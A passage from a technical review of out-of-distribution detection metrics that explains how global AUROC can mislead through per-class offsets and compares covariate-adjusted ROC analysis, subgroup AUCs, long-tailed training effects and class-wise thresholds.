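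A high global AUROC alongside poor detection within classes is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) retells the classic example of a new medical treatment that has a higher survival rate than the old one among men and among women, but a lower rate among all patients. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic example for ROC curves, in which the horizontal coordinate is used to predict where points on a map are dense. Its AUROC is 0.73 on the whole map, but 0.47 and 0.50 in the map's two regions.

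*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the paradox cannot occur if both sides of a comparison average over the groups with the same weights. Example B compares the share of ID inputs flagged, which weights the two classes 90% and 10%, with the share of OOD inputs flagged, which weights them 10% and 90%. If the ID and OOD inputs were spread over the classes in the same proportions, the global AUROC would be exactly 0.5, however large the offset between the classes.

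Offsets can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector runs on the same classifier and inputs as the one in example B. It has no offset between the classes, and its OOD scores are on average one point higher than its ID scores in each class. Its AUROC is 0.76 in each class and 0.76 overall. A benchmark that ranks detectors by overall AUROC would place it well below the detector in example B, which scores 0.89 overall but does no better than chance in either class.

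The success of the detector in example B depends on a favourable mix of inputs, which developers cannot count on. In this test set, the predicted class carries information about whether an input is OOD, so a user who encountered the same mix would catch 85% of the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs were divided between the classes in the same way as the ID inputs, the same scores would give a global AUROC of 0.50, and if the OOD inputs were all predicted as class 1, it would be 0.45. An operator who looks at an input predicted as class 2 also learns nothing from the score, because the detector flags nearly everything in that class.

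### Example C: good detection that the global value understates

In example C, OOD inputs score three points higher than ID inputs in both classes, so the within-class AUROC is 0.983 in each. But class 2 has an offset of three points, which puts its ID inputs at the same level as the OOD inputs in class 1. In the quarter of comparisons that pair these two groups, the detector does no better than chance. The global AUROC is therefore (0.983 + 0.983 + 1.000 + 0.500)/4 = 0.867, slightly lower than in example B.

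The global AUROC correctly describes what a detector can do with a single threshold for all inputs, and the overlap between the two groups is a real problem for such a detector. The AUROC is misleading only when used to judge whether the scores contain the information needed to find OOD inputs within a class.

The global AUROC can be higher or lower than the within-class AUROC, depending on how the ID and OOD inputs are distributed across the classes. If we keep the scores from example C but use the shares from example B, so that most ID inputs are in the low-scoring class and most OOD inputs are in the high-scoring one, the global AUROC rises to 0.992. If we reverse the shares, it falls to 0.592. The within-class AUROC is 0.983 in both cases. A detector could therefore have very different global AUROCs on two OOD test sets even if it separates both from the ID data equally well within every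 class.

### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves in biostatistics

Biostatisticians face the same problem with medical tests. They measure how well a marker, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood, separates people with a disease (cases) from people without it (controls). A covariate is another property that may affect the marker, such as the patient's age or the hospital that measured the marker. In OOD detection, the marker is the OOD score, the cases are OOD inputs, the controls are ID inputs, and the covariate is the predicted class.

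*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives a medical counterpart to example B. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels, and men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it. Some of PSA's apparent accuracy in the pooled ROC curve therefore comes from age. A doctor already knows the patient's age and wants to know how well PSA separates men with cancer from men of the same age without it.

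*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a marker at two study centres and shows that the pooled ROC curve can err in either direction with the same marker distributions. Controls at one centre have higher values than controls at the other, but the marker separates cases from controls equally well at both. The pooled curve is too optimistic when 36% of the people at the low-value centre and 83% of those at the high-value centre are cases, and too pessimistic when half the people at each centre are cases. The first scenario has the borrowed separation of example B, although its marker also works within each centre, and the second corresponds to example C.

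One standard remedy is to draw a separate, covariate-specific ROC curve for each value of the covariate. If the covariate is the predicted class, the area under each curve is a within-class AUROC. The other is the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which compares each case only with controls that have the same covariate value. It is the average of the covariate-specific curves, weighted by the number of cases with each value. For OOD detection, its area is Σ_k q_k AUROC_k, the mean within-class AUROC weighted by the fraction q_k of OOD inputs predicted as class k.

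The adjusted area is 0.96 for example A, 0.50 for B and 0.98 for C. The adjustment corrects the global value in B and C but leaves A unchanged. Janes and Pepe note that the pooled and adjusted curves are the same when the covariate does not affect the marker among controls. Example A meets this condition because ID scores have the same distribution in both classes. The adjustment removes the effect of offsets between classes, as would calibrating the scores so that ID inputs have the same distribution in every class. However, the adjusted area is still an average, so it can hide a rare class that fails. When a covariate affects how well the marker works, Janes and Pepe recommend estimating the covariate-specific curves, but they still consider the adjusted curve a useful summary, especially for studies too small to estimate each curve precisely.

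Balancing the test set does not remove the need for the adjustment. In data from the Physicians' Health Study, researchers had matched each of 429 men who later developed prostate cancer with three men of about the same age who did not. Cases and controls therefore had almost the same distribution of ages, so PSA could not appear more predictive just because it is correlated with age. But Janes and Pepe point out that matching also makes the unadjusted curve too low, as in example C. Using the adjusted curve, they estimated that PSA could identify 27% of the future cases at a false alarm rate of 5% for men of every age. An evaluator of OOD detectors who chooses ID inputs to match the class shares of the OOD inputs would likewise have to adjust the AUROC.

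The direction of a pooled curve's error is also hard to guess from the curve itself. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) reports cases where the pooled and adjusted curves cross, so pooling overstates performance at some false alarm rates and understates it at others.

Janes and colleagues have a reservation about the adjusted area too, because the probability of ranking a pair correctly has no direct clinical meaning when a doctor never has to decide which of two patients is the case. They prefer the share of cases that a test detects when every covariate group has the same false alarm rate. In OOD detection, this is one minus the miss rate at class-wise thresholds, averaged over all OOD inputs.

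### Subgroup AUCs in toxicity classification

A toxicity classifier scores online comments by how likely they are to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted to know whether such classifiers treat comments differently when they mention a particular identity, such as a religion or sexual orientation. For each identity, they compute three AUROCs, which they call AUCs:

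- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the identity.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares non-toxic comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that do not.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the identity with non-toxic comments that do not.

Every comparison in these measures includes at least one comment from the subgroup. Borkan and colleagues chose this design so that results from other groups cannot hide errors in a small group.

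They tested two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public service for moderating comments, on 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences with the word almost perfectly, but a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. This is the pattern of example C, where an offset hides good separation within a group. The later version, trained with extra data to reduce the bias, scored 1.00 and 0.91.

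Real comments were harder for the first version, which gave toxic and non-toxic short comments about homosexuality almost entirely overlapping scores. Both kinds scored about as high as toxic comments on other subjects. In the whole dataset of 1.8 million comments, 28% of those about homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall. As in example B, the group has high scores and a large share of positive cases. The classifier can therefore rank toxic comments about homosexuality above most harmless comments on other subjects, even if it separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group.

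The three measures apply to OOD detection if OOD inputs take the place of toxic comments and each predicted class is a subgroup. For class 2 in example C, the within-class AUROC is 0.98. The AUROC is 0.50 for its ID inputs against OOD inputs in the other class, and 1.00 for its OOD inputs against ID inputs in the other class. Together, these values show both the good separation within the class and the offset between classes. The three measures are also easier to manage than the full set of A_kl, because a thousand classes give 3,000 values instead of a million.

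Reporting only within-class AUROCs can hide a problem in the cross-class comparisons. Kallus and Zhou trained a score to predict reoffending on data from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in US courts. They compared people who did not reoffend within two years with people who committed a violent offence. The AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants, which suggests similar performance. But the probability that the score ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a White defendant who committed a violent offence was 0.604. With the groups reversed, it was 0.813.

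In criminal justice, such a difference between groups is unfair in itself, because courts may use one ranking for both. For an OOD detector, an offset between the "cat" and "dog" scores matters only if the system compares them, as it does whenever it applies one threshold to both classes. Assessing a system with a global threshold therefore also requires the cross-class values.

### Do other pooled measures avoid the problem?

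Sudjianto and Liu suggest supplementing the AUROC with measures that don't compare inputs across classes. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability that an input is OOD and the outcome, which is 1 for an OOD input and 0 for an ID input. Lower values are better. The overall Brier score is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, so an evaluator can see how much each class contributes.

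The Brier score can still miss the failure in example B. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so that 10% of the inputs in class 1 and 90% of those in class 2 are OOD. A detector that gives every input in class 1 a probability of 0.1 and every input in class 2 a probability of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09 in each class, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The detector assigns the same probability to all inputs within a class, but it scores well because that probability matches the share of OOD inputs in that class of this test set. Many OOD scores, including the energy and distance scores, are also not probabilities, so a developer would have to convert them before computing a Brier score.

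*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* proposes the area under the threshold curve as a complement to the AUROC, but this measure has a similar weakness. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and averages the areas under the false alarm rate and the miss rate as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. The first area equals the mean ID score and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score, so the measure depends only on the difference between the two pooled means. In example B, before any rescaling, the mean score is 0.3 for ID inputs and 2.7 for OOD inputs, although ID and OOD inputs have the same mean within each class.

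## Why does detection differ from one predicted class to another?

Four causes come up repeatedly in the research. A class may have few training images, or the OOD inputs assigned to it may be unusually hard to detect. An OOD input may share the features that distinguish the class from the other training classes. The classifier may also recognize the class by a misleading cue, such as a typical background.

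Some causes shift all the scores in a class up or down, which creates offsets like those in examples B and C. Others give the ID and OOD inputs in a class similar scores, so no threshold can separate them.

Researchers have studied class rarity more than other possible causes, but mainly by grouping ID inputs by their true class. They have measured only a few quantities by predicted class, such as how missed OOD inputs are distributed across the classes. The evidence on resemblance and misleading cues is pooled over classes or grouped by the kind of OOD input, so the effect on any one predicted class has to be inferred. Box plots from road scenes show that the typical maximum logit differs between predicted classes, but they do not show the reason for the difference.

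### Rare training classes

Many real training sets are long-tailed, meaning a few "head" classes have many examples and many "tail" classes have few. A classifier trained on such data learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Suppose 90% of the training images show dogs and 10% show cats. Before considering the image, the odds are 9 to 1 for "dog", and by Bayes' rule the evidence from the image multiplies these odds.

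| Image | Evidence in the image | Prediction | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 27 to 1 for "dog" | dog | 0.996 |
| Cat | 27 to 1 for "cat" | cat | 0.75 |
| House number | none either way | dog | 0.90 |

MSP therefore rates the cat as more likely to be OOD than the house number. If the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs, the top probability would be 0.96 for both animals and 0.50 for the house number, so MSP would correctly rate the house number as more likely to be OOD than either animal.

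The error in this example comes from an offset between the classes. Among the inputs predicted as "dog", the house number still has a higher OOD score than the dog. With two classes, the classes' shares of the training data add the same constant to the log-odds of every input. This can change an input's predicted class, but not the order of the MSP scores among inputs that stay in the same predicted class.

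Scarce training data can also make the ID and OOD scores within a class overlap, which an offset does not explain. For example, a network trained on very few cats may not learn features that distinguish cats from unfamiliar objects.

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the overall effect of class imbalance by training six detectors separately on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR10-LT, a version with 100 times as many images of the most common class (airplanes) as of the rarest (trucks). MSP's AUROC fell from 85.86% to 72.28%. The other five detectors also train on auxiliary outliers, which are images from outside the ten classes, and their AUROCs fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. One of these five, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes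 when the input is an outlier. Its AUROC fell from 96.68% to 89.92%.

CIFAR10-LT also has fewer training images in total, so imbalance may not explain the whole drop. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, controlled for this by drawing a balanced and a long-tailed training set of the same size from ImageNet-1K. All four detectors they compared this way, including MSP and energy, performed worse with the long-tailed set.

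### Which classes do the errors fall on?

Wang and colleagues plotted the features of 100 test images from each class together with 100 OOD images to see which classes cause the drop. In the network trained on CIFAR10-LT with Outlier Exposure, rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with the OOD images, while airplanes, cars and birds were well separated from them. In the network trained on balanced data, all ten classes were well separated. The plot suggests a real loss of separation, but it groups ID images by true class rather than predicted class, and compressing many feature dimensions into a picture can distort the overlap.

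In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted errors by class. They set a global threshold that caught 95% of the OOD inputs, then recorded the true class of each ID input the detector flagged and the predicted class of each OOD input it accepted. Most false alarms were inputs from rare classes, while the classifier assigned most of the accepted OOD inputs to common classes. This pattern held for Outlier Exposure, for an energy-based detector and for Wang and colleagues' method.

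The second count groups OOD inputs by predicted class, but it is not a miss rate. If the classifier assigns half of all OOD inputs to "airplane", that class will have half of the misses even if the detector works equally well for every class. According to Liu, Fu and colleagues, the OOD inputs that the detectors caught were not concentrated in the common classes, which would imply a higher miss rate for those classes. But their supporting table lists average prediction probabilities (0.11 to 0.16 across the ten classes with Outlier Exposure), not the number of inputs in each class.

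Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, found a similar pattern in average scores. They used a long-tailed dataset with 100 classes, added an outlier class to the classifier, and used that class's probability as the OOD score. ID images from rare classes often had much higher OOD scores than those from common classes, and the classifier often assigned OOD images to common classes with high confidence. These results are consistent with an offset, since they suggest that both ID and OOD inputs score low in the common classes. But averages don't measure how much the two distributions overlap within a class.

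### Is the problem in rare classes only an offset?

Jiang and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They divided the true classes of a long-tailed ImageNet subset into common classes (more than 100 training images each), rare classes (fewer than 20), and a group in between. They compared each group's ID images with a random sample of OOD images. For detection they used GradNorm, which uses the gradient of the difference between the classifier's output and a uniform distribution over the classes. The table shows GradNorm's AUROC before and after a correction for class frequency.

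| OOD dataset | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68% → 87.56% | 82.51% → 93.38% | 82.51% → 91.23% |
| SUN | 73.13% → 68.13% | 75.13% → 81.82% | 74.57% → 77.05% |
| Places | 68.86% → 61.71% | 71.64% → 78.51% | 70.67% → 72.36% |
| Textures | 51.61% → 52.56% | 58.62% → 69.40% | 57.31% → 63.05% |

The uncorrected results do not fully support the usual account of rare classes. On three of the four OOD datasets, the AUROC was higher for rare classes than for common ones, and on iNaturalist it was almost the same. But the miss rate was 3 to 9 points higher for rare classes when the detector accepted 95% of the ID images in each group. Unlike the AUROC, which depends on all the ID images, this miss rate depends on where the most unusual 5% score. A minority of unusual images may therefore cause much of the difficulty with rare classes. GradNorm was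 less sensitive to imbalance than the other detectors, so the gap could be larger for MSP or energy.

The correction rests on a claim about what the classifier should output for an OOD input. If the input carries no information about the training classes, the probabilities should equal the classes' shares of the training data, as they do for the house number in the example with cats and dogs. MSP and GradNorm implicitly treat a uniform output as the most unusual one. Jiang and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the training shares. If π_c is the share of class c, the corrected MSP score is

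S = −max_c (p_c − π_c)

The house number's score is then 0 and the cat's is −0.65, so they are in the right order. The dog's score is only −0.10, because its top probability of 0.996 is only slightly above the 90% share of dogs. As long as the predicted class also has the largest difference p_c − π_c, the correction subtracts a constant within each class, so the within-class AUROC doesn't change.

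The same trade-off probably explains the results for SUN and Places. An output concentrated on a common class is closer to the training shares than one concentrated on a rare class, so the correction makes common-class images look more unusual. The overall AUROC rose on both datasets, which hid drops of 5 and 7 points in the AUROC for common classes.

Liu, Fu and colleagues propose another correction. They take a detector's estimate of the probability that x is ID and multiply it by

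β(x) = Σ_k γ_k(x) P(k | x, ID) / π_k

where P(k | x, ID) is the classifier's probability for class k and γ_k(x) is a positive scaling factor. With the 90% and 10% shares from the example and a constant γ of ½, β is 5 for a confident prediction of "cat" and 0.56 for a confident prediction of "dog". When predictions are confident and γ is constant, β is almost the same for all inputs in a predicted class, so it hardly changes their order. It mainly moves the classes relative to each other.

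The derivation does not prove that imbalance causes an offset of exactly this size, because it assumes that the overall distribution of inputs stays the same when the class shares change. This is possible only if the inputs within the classes also change. The researchers treat γ as a parameter to learn, and their experiments give more useful evidence than the derivation.

Their baseline detector had an AUROC of 90.06% on CIFAR10-LT. Applying β after training, with a constant γ, raised this to 90.34%, and estimating a different γ for each predicted class raised it to 90.86%. Building the correction into training and letting γ vary with the input raised it to 92.23%. Training can change the features and improve separation within classes, while rescaling finished scores mostly changes comparisons between classes. The larger gain from training suggests that an offset between classes is only part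 of the problem, although a pooled AUROC cannot show where the additional gain came from.

Improving classification of rare classes does not necessarily improve detection. Wang and colleagues combined Outlier Exposure with three standard methods for long-tailed classification. On CIFAR10-LT, all three combinations had a slightly lower AUROC (89.34% to 89.58%) than Outlier Exposure alone (89.92%). During training, their own method pushes the features of rare-class images, but not common-class images, away from those of outliers. Over six runs, it raised the average AUROC from 89.77% to 90.99%.

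Later methods also address both scores and features. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng and Ge, 2025) adjusts each class's temperature, which controls how sharply the classifier's probabilities respond to differences between logits. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) refines the features with a graph that links related images. Both papers report better overall detection. Udayangani and colleagues still describe weak performance on rare classes as a problem with existing detectors.

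### Where OOD inputs land

Real classifiers produce different outputs for different OOD inputs, and each output favours particular classes. For example, they often mistake Bitterwolf and colleagues' fur seals for sea lions. The theory behind the class-share correction doesn't account for this, because it assumes that OOD inputs are independent of the training classes. Taken literally, that assumption implies the same output for every OOD input, and a uniform output if the training set is balanced. The training shares may still describe the average output over a varied OOD set.

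The classifier's predictions determine which OOD inputs the detector has to find in each class. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.50 on fur seals and 0.98 on pictures of textures, whichever ID images we compare them with. If 80% of the OOD inputs predicted as "sea lion" are fur seals and the rest are textures, the AUROC within that class is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.60. If another class has the opposite proportions, its AUROC is 0.88. This difference comes entirely from the mix of OOD inputs, so it could disappear or reverse with another test set.

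When a classifier assigns more OOD inputs to some classes than to others, the weight of each class in the global AUROC changes, and a class can receive OOD inputs that the detector cannot separate from ID inputs. This effect is distinct from a shift in scores. Common training classes tend to receive many of the accepted OOD inputs, but frequency does not explain every case. *DNN-GDITD* (Chudasama, Surisetty et al., 2024), a paper on detection in tabular data, mentions a self-driving car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, even though cars encounter yellow lights less often than red or green ones.

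Outliers used in training can also be unevenly distributed. Balanced energy regularization, a 2023 method by Choi, Jeong and Choi, addresses this by adapting the training penalty to each outlier. In the comparison by Liu, Fu and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 92.56% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 89.31% for an energy-based method that treats all outliers the same. This supports the idea that the distribution of outliers matters, but does not show how the gain was divided among predicted classes.

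In *DCAC*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the visual similarity of images that a classifier had assigned to the same class. On average, the OOD images assigned with low confidence were more similar to OOD images assigned with high confidence than to ID images. This held for both a ResNet-50 and CLIP, a model that links images with text.

This comparison directly measures image similarity by predicted class, but it does not measure detection. It also does not show how much the shared prediction matters, because images from one OOD dataset may resemble each other whatever their predicted class, and the comparison does not include OOD images assigned to different classes.

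Wu and colleagues use the similarity to correct overconfident predictions while the system is running:

1. If the classifier's probabilities for a test image are unusually spread out, the method stores its features and probabilities in a cache for the predicted class. Each cache holds up to 20 images, and new images replace the oldest.
2. The method compares each new test image with the cached images. It lowers the logits of the classes to which the classifier gave high probabilities for similar cached images.
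3. An ordinary detector computes its OOD score from the corrected logits.

With a strong existing detector on ImageNet-1K, the method reduced the average miss rate on four OOD datasets from 22.81% to 16.26% when the detector accepted 95% of ID images, and raised the AUROC from 95.12% to 96.40%. The AUROC gain was larger on SSB-hard, a harder OOD dataset, where MSP's AUROC rose from 72.16% to 77.38%.

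Wu and colleagues also compared the separate caches with one shared cache of 20,000 images. The separate caches worked better when the OOD images came from one dataset after another. They suggest that the classifier assigns most landscape photographs from Places to classes related to scenery. These photographs can fill a shared cache and become a poor reference for the next dataset. A limit of 20 images per class prevents this. The explanation is plausible, but they did not report how many Places images were assigned to each class.

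The cached images need to resemble the OOD inputs the system will encounter. In tests with CLIP, filling the caches in advance with 800 images from the OOD test sets raised the AUROC to 95.28%, from 94.68% with empty caches. Using OOD images from an unrelated dataset instead lowered it slightly, to 94.60%. A correction for one mix of OOD inputs may therefore help little with another.

### Resemblance to the features that define a class

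A classifier can confidently assign an OOD input to a class even if the input doesn't look like a typical member of that class. The paper *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has features that separate the two, even though it looks like neither.

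A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes two features. The first, a, is positive for pointed shapes, which are typical of cats, and negative for rounded shapes, which are typical of dogs. The second, b, measures fur. Because cats and dogs both have fur, b does not help to tell them apart, and the classifier uses only a:

z_cat = a and z_dog = −a

A cat with a = 3 and b = 5 gets the logits 3 and −3. An airplane with a = 3 and b = 0 gets the same logits, so both images get a probability of 0.998 for "cat". MSP, maximum logit and energy cannot distinguish the two images because all three scores depend only on the logits. If every OOD input in the "cat" class were like this airplane and every ID input were like this cat, the within-class AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

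A distance score could detect the missing fur if the feature vector included b, but computing b would do little to help a network trained only to separate cats from dogs. The position paper argues that feature-based detectors have their own mismatch, because being far from the training features is not the same as being OOD. It also argues that both families of detectors have errors that no simple fix can remove.

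This mechanism destroys separation and could affect classes very differently. If the network recognises a class by one simple feature, any OOD input with that feature can be mistaken for that class. Accidental matches are less likely when a class requires a combination of features. This is a prediction from the argument, not a measured result.

The fur seals are probably a real example, because a similar network trained with a "fur seal" class classified most of them correctly. But that network had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect on the "sea lion" class.

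The position paper also says that larger models, more data and training with outliers do not remove the underlying mismatch, although they may still help. In Wang and colleagues' tests on balanced CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 96.68%, compared with 85.86% for MSP on an ordinarily trained network. Training with outliers can teach a network features that separate those outliers from the training classes. But an OOD input that differs from the training outliers may still share all the features that the network uses to recognise a class.

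The findings of Wu and colleagues limit this argument. If the OOD images in a predicted class resemble each other more than they resemble the ID images, the network's features retain some information that could separate the two groups. Ordinary scores such as MSP or energy may not use that information, but a method with access to OOD examples can. A low within-class AUROC for these scores therefore does not prove that the features are useless for detection in that class.

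CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, so resemblance to the text matters as well as visual resemblance. Wu and colleagues observed that some OOD images match the text for a particular class surprisingly well even though they look clearly different from its images. In some predicted classes, this could produce confident errors that a person would not expect from looking at the pictures.

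### Misleading backgrounds

A classifier may recognize a class by a feature that isn't part of the object. In Waterbirds, a dataset designed to study this problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier can use the background to predict the kind of bird, and an empty lake may then look to it like a water bird.

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, so the background alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for the matching bird. If the bird's shape provides independent evidence of the same strength, a water bird on water gets odds of 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. An empty lake gets 0.95 from the background alone. A water bird on land gets only 0.50 because the evidence from its shape and background cancels out, so MSP rates it as more unusual than the empty lake.

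If the classifier relies only on the background, a bird on water and an empty lake get the same OOD score, so the detector can't separate them. If the classifier also uses the bird's shape, the typical water bird still scores lower than the lake, and detection is only partly impaired. How much detection suffers within the "water bird" class therefore depends on how strongly the classifier relies on the background and on how many OOD images show water.

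Ming, Yin and Li developed a test with Waterbirds as the ID data and background scenes from Places as the OOD data. Liu, Fu and colleagues used this design to evaluate the method of Wang and colleagues, and found that adding their own correction raised the AUROC from 79.00% to 83.27%. On CIFAR10-LT, the uncorrected method reached 84.43% even with OOD images of similar everyday objects, but this is only a loose comparison because the training data differ.

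The result shows that background scenes are difficult OOD inputs for this classifier, but not how the difficulty differs between "water bird" and "land bird". The improvement is also hard to interpret because the correction was designed for unequal class sizes, and the dataset has more of one kind of bird than the other. The correction may have reduced the effect of this imbalance without making the classifier rely less on the background.

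Wu and colleagues suggest that OOD images with the same predicted class resemble each other partly because of background cues. For example, images of lakes would cluster in a class that the network associates with water. They cite earlier research for this explanation but did not test it by changing the backgrounds in their own images.

Rare classes may be especially vulnerable because their few training images can show only a few backgrounds. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) addresses this by cutting out images from rare classes and placing them over varied OOD images during training, with the aim of making the network use features of the object instead of its usual surroundings. In the comparison by Liu, Fu and colleagues, the full method had an AUROC of 92.87% on CIFAR10-LT, against 89.77% for Outlier Exposure. *EAT* also adds several classes for outliers, so this difference does not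 measure the effect of the new backgrounds alone.

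## What does one threshold for all classes do to each class?

OOD detectors usually turn a score into a decision with a global threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* treats the threshold as a choice that every practical application has to make. As in the earlier example with cats and dogs, a global threshold can flag many ID inputs in high-scoring classes and few in the rest, even if the overall false alarm rate is what the developer intended.

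Guarrera and colleagues measured these differences in a June 2022 workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR. For seven image classifiers, they set a global threshold that accepted 95% of ID images and calculated the share accepted in each predicted class. The classifiers covered everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows their results for the maximum logit. The last column, which compares miss rates under global and class-wise thresholds, is discussed below.

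| Classifier | Classes | ID images accepted, lowest and highest class | Average miss rate, global → class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10 | 91.2% and 97.5% | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 10 | 88.9% and 98.3% | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| SVHN WideResNet | 10 | 91.0% and 96.7% | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| GTSRB AlexNet | 43 | 75.9% and 100% | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | 83.8% and 100% | 0.73 → 0.71 |
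| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 100 | 82.5% and 100% | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| ImageNet DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9% and 100% | 0.57 → 0.65 |

On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the false alarm rate therefore ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across classes, although the overall rate was 5%. On ImageNet it ranged from zero to 27.1%. Part of the ImageNet spread is sampling noise, because there are only about 50 test images per class, but a class with a true rate of 5% would almost never reach 27.1% by chance.

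The energy score gave similar ranges. Detectors that learn a boundary from the logits of ID data did much worse on traffic signs. One of them, a one-class support vector machine, accepted all ID images in one predicted class and only 0.8% in another, even though Guarrera and colleagues had tuned it on data from the test distributions to find its best possible performance.

### False alarms under label shift

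Unequal false alarm rates also make the overall rate depend on how common each class is. If π_c is the share of true class c among the ID inputs and f_c is its false alarm rate, the overall rate is Σ_c π_c f_c. Suppose the detector flags 2% of cats and 8% of dogs. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 5%. If 90% of the animals are dogs, it rises to 7.4%, even though the detector and the rate for each class are the same.

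Guarrera and colleagues simulated this with the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. They drew thousands of random pairs of class mixes, set a global threshold for a 5% false alarm rate under the first mix, and measured the rate under the second. The measured rates spread further from 5% as the two mixes became less alike. The deviations were around one percentage point, which they consider serious because ID inputs usually far outnumber OOD inputs. An increase of one point adds 10,000 false alarms per million ID images.

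A random mix of ten classes is a mild test because high and low false-alarm rates partly cancel out. If nearly all inputs came from one class, the overall rate would approach that class's rate, which could be about 9% on this classifier and 27% on ImageNet. Guarrera and colleagues warn that an attacker could flood a system with harmless inputs from a class that triggers many false alarms. The operators might then make the detector less sensitive.

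### Class-wise thresholds and their cost

To fix this, they use class-wise thresholds that each accept 95% of the ID images in a predicted class. The classifier and the score stay the same, so a developer can add these thresholds to an existing system without retraining.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the miss rate, averaged over the OOD datasets. The miss rate rose on three classifiers, fell on two and stayed the same on two. Guarrera and colleagues describe the increase on CIFAR-10 as slight and well worth accepting, but on ImageNet the detector missed eight more of every hundred OOD images. The effect also depended on the OOD dataset. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the miss rate rose from 0.30 to 0.37 for pictures of fish but stayed at 0.62 for photographs of other objects.

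Switching from a global threshold to class-wise thresholds can raise or lower the miss rate. The threshold rises in classes where the global one flagged too many ID inputs, which lets more OOD inputs through, and falls in classes where it flagged too few, which catches more. The overall effect depends on which classes the model assigns the OOD inputs to. When Guarrera and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 WideResNet images of house numbers, it assigned most of them to a single class, so the miss rate on that dataset depended mainly on that class's threshold.

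Examples B (borrowed separation) and C (hidden skill) from the earlier discussion of the global AUROC show how large the effect can be. The overall false alarm rate in the table is always 5%.

| | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|
| Global threshold: false alarm rates in classes 1 and 2 | 0.1% and 49% | 0% and 10% |
| Global threshold: overall miss rate | 56% | 47% |
| Class-wise thresholds: false alarm rates in classes 1 and 2 | 5% and 5% | 5% and 5% |
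| Class-wise thresholds: overall miss rate | 95% | 9% |

Class-wise thresholds remove the offset that made the global threshold perform badly in example C. They also remove the offset in example B, where it was the only reason the detector caught more OOD inputs than random guessing would. So if the miss rate rises after a switch to class-wise thresholds, the global threshold may have performed well because of the mix of classes in the test set. The rise is a real loss only if OOD inputs in deployment are distributed over the classes in the same way.

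Guarrera and colleagues report miss rates only for all classes together, so their results do not show which classes have higher miss rates. In the ImageNet class where the global threshold accepted 72.9% of ID images, the class-wise threshold must be considerably more lenient, so the miss rate there can only stay the same or rise. How far it rises depends on how much the ID and OOD scores in that class overlap.

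They also tested how sensitive the results are to errors in the global threshold by shifting it randomly by up to half the distance to the most extreme class-wise threshold. The miss rate was often higher than with class-wise thresholds. This is weak evidence for their method because the comparison leaves out false alarms, which a higher global threshold reduces. They also did not shift the class-wise thresholds, although each depends on far fewer images and so is more prone to error.

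### A trade-off in liver tissue

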